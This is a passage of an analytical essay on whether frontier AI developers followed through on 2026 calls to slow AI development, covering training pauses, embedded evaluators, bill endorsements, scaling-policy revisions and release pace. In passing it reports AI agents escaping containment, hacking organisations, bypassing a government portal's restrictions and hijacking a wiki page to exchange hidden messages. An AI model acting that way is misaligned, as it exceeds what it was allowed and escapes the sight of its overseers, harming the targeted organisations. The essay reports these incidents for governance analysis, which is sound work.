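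TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, dates the escape to 20 September, while KSL's Reuters story dates it to 2 September. Depending on which date is right, OpenAI announced the halt within five days of the escape or more than three weeks after it.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a new run with better alignment training, giving up work it had already paid for. This probably cost more than any other act of restraint by a developer in 2026, although nobody outside the company knows how far the original run had got.

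OpenAI may have resumed training too early. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, which had still been there when training resumed. By then OpenAI was running its own campaign to find vulnerabilities, and letting outsiders look for them is a good sign.

### How open were the companies about incidents?

In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to track such cases regularly (ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

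Some of this openness came late. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that agents took over a wiki page to exchange messages, and that OpenAI did not disclose this while it was dealing with the Hugging Face attack. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

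On 9 September, Lehane wrote that the law should require developers to give an organisation "prompt written notice" if their models get past its security and reach protected systems or confidential information. Notice given after three months would be hard to call prompt. OpenAI may have discovered the Australian case only when it reviewed old records after July, in which case its failure was more in monitoring than in candour.

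### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" within days and said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies kept the promise, Anthropic in about a month and OpenAI in about two.

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October. Six METR staff members have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

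OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from mid-November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The inclusion of Transluce suggests that OpenAI did not want only friendly reviewers, since in September Transluce had reported that agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

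Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed how much the right to redact matters, though METR was at least free to tell readers about them. A delay matters most when a release is near, because a warning published after the release is little use to anyone deciding whether to allow it.

Amodei modelled the idea on bank supervisors, whose agency can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish a report. If Anthropic or OpenAI ignored the report, they would be embarrassed and might lose customers or staff, but no one could make them stop training.

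### Support for binding laws

OpenAI has asked for mandatory federal rules since June, and in September it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had declined to support before. One would set up a process for approving independent safety assessors, and another would set standards for AI auditors. A third would protect children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

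None of these would limit how fast OpenAI develops AI, and the DNA bill imposes duties on a different industry. OpenAI also endorsed the bills after the legislature had passed them. An endorsement at that stage may still help prevent a veto by the governor, but it does less than one made while legislators are deciding what to weaken. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, the state's law on frontier safety frameworks, in September 2025, a few days before the final votes.

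Companies and their leaders also signal their positions through political donations, which cost more than endorsements. In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Brockmans' gift was personal and came before OpenAI changed its position on state regulation, but it still makes the company's support for state laws look recent.

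### What Anthropic took out of its scaling policy

Anthropic weakened its most important promise in February 2026, four months before it called for a coordinated pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, it had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. That promise depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

The third version of the policy removed this unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the most demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, the company promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Kaplan told the magazine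 that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training while competitors continued.

Favaro and Clark made the same argument in June, so Anthropic has been consistent. But the order of events is awkward, because the company gave up a pause it could have carried out alone before asking for one that requires its rivals' participation and a verification system that doesn't exist. Amodei's 14-day wait before using new models in research restores a small part of what the February revision removed.

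In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

Anthropic may have had better safeguards than OpenAI, or less to fix, but its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. In September Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", referring to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, the company involved, stopped training. Anthropic responded with evaluators and, later, a two-week wait, which are useful but do not stop a model from being trained.

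### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

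Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

These grades show where the companies stood before the events of 2026. They came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, before OpenAI's pauses and before either company let in embedded evaluators, so they can't measure how far the companies have acted on the calls for pacing. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that publish more.

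The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and chose the indicators itself, so it is not a neutral judge. Stuart Russell, who supports that campaign, sat on the panel. A company that intends to build superintelligence will do badly on existential safety under almost any standard the institute would accept. But the low grades are consistent with what Pachocki and Hubinger admitted in September about their own companies' progress on alignment.

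### Releases, spending and stock-market listings

The September calls for pacing have not visibly slowed releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 by mid-November.

Capabilities have also continued to rise quickly. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, whose system card is dated 3 September, scored 169. Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out 67 days later. That is a rate of

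5 × 365 ÷ 67 ≈ 27 points a year,

or nearly double the earlier trend. Two models make a poor trend line, and the real rate could easily be lower. But nothing in these figures suggests a slowdown.

The models released in November 2026 don't show that OpenAI's August pause was empty, either, since Altman had said it would affect more distant releases. The 2027 models will be a better test.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion in total in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, based on amounts Fortune reported in October. Of the four, only Alphabet has a senior leader, Hassabis, who backed the direction of Amodei's plan, but Amazon and Microsoft supply computing to the companies that did call for pacing. Building a data centre doesn't contradict a slower pace, because it can run monitors and serve customers as well as train new models, but a slower company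 would find it harder to pay for.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to Martin. OpenAI postponed its listing beyond 2026, and Altman gave safety as the reason. The delay could be a real sacrifice, or it could be a prudent response to a bad year, since investors might have paid less for a company whose models had been breaking into other people's computers. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei treats AI's growing part in building its successors as a reason to slow down, but the figure could also encourage investors to buy shares.

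### Is there an agreement on pacing?

By 4 December 2026, the frontier developers had announced no agreement to limit the pace of AI development. Altman and Brockman were still proposing one on 30 November, and Kaplan replied four days later with an offer to work together on measurements. The four chief executives who supported pacing in September took on no obligation to one another.

Most of what exists is therefore voluntary, and each company can withdraw from its own undertakings.

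| Undertaking | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers under California law | Legal duty |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | In place, through private agreements |
| Slow or stop when safeguards fall short | OpenAI | Used twice, with OpenAI as the judge |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |
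| Wait 60 to 90 days | Every developer that advances the frontier | Amodei's proposal for a law |
| Stay below agreed capability thresholds | Developers that accept them | OpenAI's proposal, with no first threshold |
| Pause if rivals verifiably pause | Anthropic | An expectation, with no system to verify it |

California's law is the only binding item, and it mostly requires companies to follow policies they write themselves. It would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its promise to pause, as long as the company published and followed the new version of its policy.

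### Trapped by competition, or talking cheaply?

The companies explain this record by saying that slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. A less flattering explanation is that calling for a slowdown requires little of them and makes them look responsible. In either case, a company would keep releasing models while asking for rules that bind everybody, so the autumn's releases aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

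Anthropic's lead was brief, which supports the companies' account. At the earlier trend, a five-point lead on Epoch's index should last more than four months. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If Anthropic had held its model back for two months of extra safety work, OpenAI would have had the lead to itself. The calls also had some financial cost, since Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay.

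But OpenAI's experience weakens the claim that a company can't slow down by itself. It stopped important training runs twice, for at least 20 days in total, and by November it was level with the best of its rivals. Altman also said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Companies seem to be able to pause briefly without falling behind. It is unclear whether they could do so for six months, since no leading developer has tried.

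The pauses may also have been in OpenAI's interest regardless of what its rivals did. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the August pause the work of a "rational microeconomic actor", because nobody wants to train models that hack their containers and expose the company to lawsuits. Mowshowitz mostly agrees but still gives OpenAI credit, arguing that a company has to be willing to stop when it has little to lose before it will stop when it has a lot to lose. That is fair, but it means the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will repair a dangerous training system and much weaker evidence that it would give up a lead for everyone's safety.

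Competition probably does constrain the companies, and they have also tended to choose the less demanding responses to it. They have published essays, endorsed bills that had already passed and predicted what they would do if others acted first. The evaluators, the monitoring and the abandoned training run were more demanding, but none of these requires a company to hold back a finished model that it considers safe enough to sell.

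A bill in Congress that specified the length of Amodei's waiting period would be a better test. A company that really felt trapped in the race should want the bill to pass, because the law would free it. It would lobby for the bill before the vote and oppose attempts to shorten the wait. A company that had only wanted to look responsible would praise the principle and criticize the details. This test has been easy to avoid so far, since Trump has said that the United States won't be "putting on brakes".

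Legal permission to coordinate would test the companies in a similar way. A pact might violate antitrust law, so they now have a good excuse for not signing one. If the government removed that risk and they still failed to agree on a limit within a few months, competition with each other would no longer be much of an excuse, though competition from Meta and the Chinese developers might still be.

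The remaining evidence is inside the companies. Internal emails could show whether managers treated the calls for pacing as a plan or as publicity, and some may become public through the antitrust suit over those calls or California's suit against OpenAI over the break-in. Release schedules would be more useful. If a company's records showed that it had a profitable model ready, with no faults to fix, and still delayed its release, the cynical explanation would be hard to maintain. The embedded evaluators are in the best position to see those schedules, if the companies include them in the agreed scope and don't redact the dates.
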